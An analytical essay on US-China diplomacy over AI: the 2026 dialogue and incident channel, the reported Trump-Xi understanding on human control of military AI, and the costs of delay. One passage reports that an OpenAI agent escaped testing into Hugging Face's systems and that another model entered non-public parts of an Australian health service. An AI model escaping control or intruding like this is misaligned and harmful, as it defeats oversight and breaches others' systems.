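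Two quite different American administrations both decided to talk to China about AI, which Edelman thought significant. But the new officials had to start almost from the beginning, because the people who had represented the United States in Geneva had left and there was no joint document to work from.

### A dialogue with two names

The new AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations. In September 2026, the weekend before Xi's state visit, Bessent met Chinese officials in the United States for an eighth round of economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

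In 2026, AI went to the Treasury and the commerce ministry, apparently because theirs was the channel that worked. None of the earlier proposals, including the American commission's, had assigned it to them.

For most of the state visit, it looked as if the preparations would produce nothing formal. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night, Friday 25 September, the White House published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government followed on Saturday.

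ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions side by side. They match almost word for word, but Washington calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Under both versions, the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

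The two governments had not settled on a shared name for their subject. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials kept writing "AI". Bessent's remarks do not support the reading that the American name leaves ordinary AI outside the dialogue, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human beings.

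The incident channel is the most practical result, and its closest official precedent is the 2015 hotline for cyber incidents. In 2015 the two governments named the ministers in charge and fixed a regular timetable, but the 2026 texts do neither. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be before either side used the channel, or what each would tell the other.

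Experts in the unofficial talks had also worked on standards for investigating accidents, but only those involving weapons. The new channel apparently has a broader purpose. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes it as a way for both countries to find out quickly if a model has escaped or run out of control.

People involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left three specific questions for November: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how fast, and how to include other countries in the discussion. The first question closely resembles work the Track II teams began in February 2025, when they exchanged definitions of AI risks. The account's writer had also interviewed a central participant in those unofficial talks. That interview is the best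 sign that the experts' work influenced the new agenda, although it doesn't prove that any negotiator used it.

The Chinese foreign ministry, which had led the Chinese delegation in 2024, seemed to have lost its leading role. On 8 October a reporter asked its spokeswoman when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

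China kept its older position on venues. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), another spokesman was asked whether the bilateral talks would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said China was willing to continue them alongside work at the United Nations, which should be the main channel.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

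Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The National Committee's experts had asked for such talks in 2019, but many others had done so since, so his speaking to the committee does not show that he took the idea from them.

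Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

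These promises would treat the patrol drone, which strikes without human approval, very differently. A rule about any military decision would probably require a person to confirm the strike, a requirement neither government has accepted at the UN talks. A rule about launching major operations would allow the drone, since a person sent it out and a single strike is hardly a major operation. Almost no army today would begin a large operation without a human decision, so the narrower promise would constrain either side very little.

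The Chinese account does not settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention weapons, an agreement on military decisions, the new dialogue or the incident channel. But it reports another agreement from the meeting, to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole, so it was not omitting agreements as a rule.

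Xi's sentence can be traced to China's AI ethics guidelines of September 2021, which call for AI to stay under human control at all times. The magazine Caixin used the same Chinese words in its headline on the Shenzhen meeting. The phrase is therefore older than the official dialogue, but it was never specifically about war. The guidelines dealt with matters such as people's right to stop using an AI service.

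In Lima, both governments published the promise on nuclear weapons in nearly identical terms. The only source for the Shenzhen agreement is a television interview with one American official, Bessent, who had travelled with Trump. Xi may well have agreed with what Trump said in the room, but China has not publicly confirmed any commitment made there on military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

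While he was in Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global rules on AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that he opposed global rules. His position is compatible with Bessent's account, because a president can dislike worldwide regulation and still make a promise to one rival. But the promise is unlikely to become a detailed rule with inspections soon, given his opposition.

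Competition over chips went on throughout. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent defended such limits and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

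### Whether the November round took place

The two governments had promised another round of their dialogue for November, but by 5 December neither was known to have announced that it had happened. There is no published date, list of delegates or result. On 24 November, five days after the presidents had met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as planned for that month in a Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

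Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The American wording was loose enough to allow this, since it specified only an "exchange" by November, and Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. Or they may have met without announcing it. In either case, nobody has published an answer to the questions the Chinese negotiators put off in September, including which incidents the two countries must report to each other.

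Abiri welcomed the incident channel but pointed out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss next the requirements a developer must meet before releasing a powerful system, but thought American policy stood in the way. Bessent had included pre-release testing on his own list, so the subject is at least open to discussion in Washington. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

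## What was lost by waiting?

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed, at least on paper, to much of what Fu Ying and John Allen had asked for in 2020. How much the delay mattered depends on what the two countries could have agreed to sooner and whether anything went wrong in the meantime.

The useful comparison is with a world in which the United States and China were still military rivals but did not compete over AI, because without the military rivalry they would hardly need a hotline. In that world there would have been no blacklists, chip controls or talk of a race.

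| Possible loss | Likely without the contest over AI? | Recovered by December 2026? | How late, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI weapons before armies deployed them widely | Doubtful | In part, through a reported understanding | Almost six years |
| A promise of human control over nuclear use | Possible | Yes | About three years and eight months |
| A channel for warning of AI incidents | Possible for military accidents, unlikely for frontier AI | Agreed, but not known to be working | About five and a half years |
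| Officials who knew each other and shared terms | Probable | Briefly in 2024, then again from 2026 | Almost three and a half years |
| Chinese members in early expert bodies | Possible | In some bodies | More than three years |

### Limits on AI weapons

In his half of the essays with Fu, John Allen argued for limiting AI-enabled weapons quickly. He wrote in December 2020 that most of them "have not yet been widely deployed", and he expected support for limits to shrink once they were.

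So far the two governments have become more willing to accept rules as the weapons have matured, though if Allen was right they should have become less willing. In 2018 China offered to ban only a weapon that hardly any army would want, but in September 2026 it accepted a UN definition that covers ordinary attack drones. Two months later, by Bessent's account, Xi agreed with Trump that humans should take part in military decisions. But Allen may yet prove right that giving up existing weapons would become difficult, since neither government has done so.

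Washington probably would not have accepted real limits in 2020 even without a contest over AI. In March 2021, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposed a global ban, expected the weapons to bring military and even humanitarian benefits, and judged the Pentagon's existing procedures adequate. The commission also thought nobody yet had the technical means to verify limits on AI weapons. Its reasoning rested partly on distrust of rivals, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes its view that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". At most, the two countries plausibly lost an early joint statement on human oversight.

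### A way to warn of accidents

An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. American and Chinese experts gave this warning in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a full crisis channel. The two governments could have done this in 2019 at almost no cost. A more ambitious model is the pair of nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes as a common precedent for an AI channel. That agreement came about four decades into the Cold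 War, so rivals have been very late to set up such channels before.

An early channel might not have worked, though. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that during the 2023 balloon crisis the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a hotline set up for such emergencies. The Chinese army did not connect the call. And no one has documented an AI accident between the two countries before 2023 that a hotline would have helped to contain.

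The need became much clearer in 2026. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that in June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. Neither incident is known to have affected China, but a similar one could.

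If one of these systems had broken into a Chinese network that summer, the two governments would have had no agreed AI channel to explain it. They promised one in Washington that September, about five and a half years after the American commission called for a standing dialogue on confidence-building measures. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes, the governments had still not said publicly what either side should do after an alert. A working group founded in 2021 would have had time to settle such details. The delay was a real loss, although most of its effects fall after 2022.

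In September, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel for the false alarm that Gregory Allen feared.

### Officials who knew each other

The confused May 2024 meeting in Geneva is the best evidence that officials lacked practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy specialists. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports private complaints that the meeting did not seriously engage with frontier AI.

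The meeting came almost three and a half years after Fu had called for official talks. A few earlier rounds would probably have exposed the mismatch between political and technical officials when less was at stake. The problem may not have gone away after the meeting. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) mention a rumour that China was considering sending Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the renewed talks. They feared that political officials would again face technical ones.

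Personal contacts also don't last long. Many of the Americans who might have met Chinese counterparts in 2019 were political appointees who left in January 2021, and their successors left four years later. When the talks resumed in 2026, the US Treasury and China's commerce ministry led them, so friendships between defence officials would have been of little use.

A more lasting benefit of dialogue is knowledge of how the other side works. In 2021 the American commission saw "little evidence" that rivals had equally rigorous procedures for making AI weapons safe and lawful. That may have been a fair judgment of Chinese practice, or it may have shown how little Americans knew about it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that dialogue helps each side understand the other even when neither trusts the other. An official who claims to take a risk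 seriously may be lying, but a few hours of conversation often make it clear whether the other side has thought about it. Without such contact, Sheehan writes, leaders will assume that the other side is ignoring safety to win the race.

This loss is the most convincing of the possible losses for the years before 2023, because neither government would have had to promise anything to avoid it. It is also the hardest to measure.

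The US and China have not really recovered shared terms. In July 2026, Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI. Kimmel warns that such words can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. An American official listening to the speech could not be sure which Xi meant.

### Chinese experts in the early bodies

The rivalry most clearly affected the membership of the new expert bodies. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 without China, after American officials presented it as a check on the Chinese approach. Chinese experts joined a comparable global effort in October 2023, when the UN secretary-general set up an advisory body on AI. Two of its 38 members were Chinese, according to The Diplomat (2024), and the body published an interim report within about two months.

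Without the rivalry, Chinese scientists might have joined such a body three years earlier, although the partnership's founders had started with the G7 before the United States joined.

The recovery has been uneven. When the international network of AI safety institutes met in San Francisco in 2024, the American organizers did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs. China has since launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao writes that some people in Washington saw the organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition.

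Xiao also reports that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet directly, and wants them to be able to talk about safety without worrying that doing so will make later travel harder. But unofficial dialogues have multiplied. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, counted 12 between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Experts invited to these meetings may be as well connected as before, but small private meetings can't replace a body whose assessments every government receives.

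### How long the delays were

The experts' statement that AI weapons should operate under human oversight appeared on 17 December 2020, five years and eleven months before Trump and Xi reached their reported understanding on 19 November 2026.

The American commission submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). It wanted Washington to seek a Chinese commitment that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle three years and eight and a half months later, on 16 November 2024 (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

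Each gap is an upper bound on the delay that rivalry caused, because it includes time that governments would have needed anyway. The United States needed about 16 months after the commission's report to issue a similar nuclear statement with Britain and France, two of its closest allies. Subtracting those months leaves a little over two years for factors specific to China. Beijing's older resistance to strategic talks accounts for part of that time.

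Much of the waiting also took place after 2022. By the end of that year, only about 24 of the 71 months between the experts' statement and the Shenzhen meeting had passed, and 22 of the 44 months in the nuclear case. The earlier silence may still have slowed the later talks.

These figures depend on the start and end dates chosen. The count could start earlier, because without a contest over AI, somebody might have proposed the same things sooner. Starting from the experts' first meeting in October 2019 would add 14 months to the longer delay. The end date is even less certain, because China has not confirmed what Bessent reported, and if it never does, the delay has not ended.

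The texts also differ in content. The experts wanted human oversight of AI weapons in general, whereas the narrowest version of Bessent's account, reported by AsiaOne, concerns only the launch of a "major military operation". However, both governments had already accepted human responsibility for autonomous weapons at the UN in 2019, so only their promise to each other took six years.

### The case that little was lost

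Early talks might have produced only statements. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons in exchange for the other's promise, since each already had its own reasons to do so. In their view, "what was negotiated was the timing and context of the announcement". If so, the delay did not change how either military controlled its weapons.

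Their argument leaves out the reassurance the commission hoped such promises would give. But Washington had already published its own commitment in 2022, so after that the delay deprived the Americans of reassurance much more than it did the Chinese.

Kimmel's less encouraging example is the 2015 agreement on hacking. The two governments promised not to steal trade secrets with the "intent" of helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last. Kimmel also concedes to the hawks that both sides may want talks without results, for instance to add to the list of achievements after a summit or to look responsible. A working group on AI in 2019 could easily have served that purpose.

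Another worry is that China would have demanded something in return. The Carnegie Endowment discusses a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Sheehan thinks this would fail because safety takes sustained effort, and a government that agrees to it only as a concession will do it badly. He writes that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in such a deal.

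This argument is weaker against talks before October 2022, when Washington imposed countrywide chip controls. Beijing could have asked for relief for Huawei and the blacklisted AI companies, but it had less to bargain over than it did in Geneva. Starting early might therefore have made it easier to keep trade out of the talks, though it would not have protected them from a crisis over Taiwan.

The danger of giving away information is harder to dismiss, because work on safety can also make a model more capable. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Real techniques seldom come with such figures, so officials would have to guess how much each one improves safety and capability.

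Talks would also give the United States information about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who values talks as a way to learn about China's successes and failures in AI. She asked whether Washington wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her remarks would give a Chinese officer who read them good reason not to take part.

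### What experts think talks can achieve

Kimmel's poll for ChinaTalk, published in September 2026, gives some idea of how much such talks can accomplish. Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official US–China dialogue on AI safety. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six experts involved in unofficial talks or AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on both feasibility, the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and value, the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

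Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics was valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could succeed. The former officials gave only two of the twelve topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The unofficial experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the issues more urgent.

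Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that present or near-future models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- dangers from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Thirteen people is a tiny sample, and Kimmel found them through personal contacts and referrals. The former officials were all American, so the poll can't show what their Chinese counterparts considered feasible. The respondents knew that Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on nuclear weapons, which must have made that topic look easier than it did in 2019.

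Even so, the former officials' answers suggest that the two countries did not miss a great chance before 2023. Using advanced models to repair software was hardly a practical subject then, because the models were not good enough. Neither government had shown much concern that a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. Of the two topics the former officials thought more likely than not to succeed, only nuclear risk was ready for discussion in those years, and Beijing had been refusing official talks on it since long before the contest over AI.
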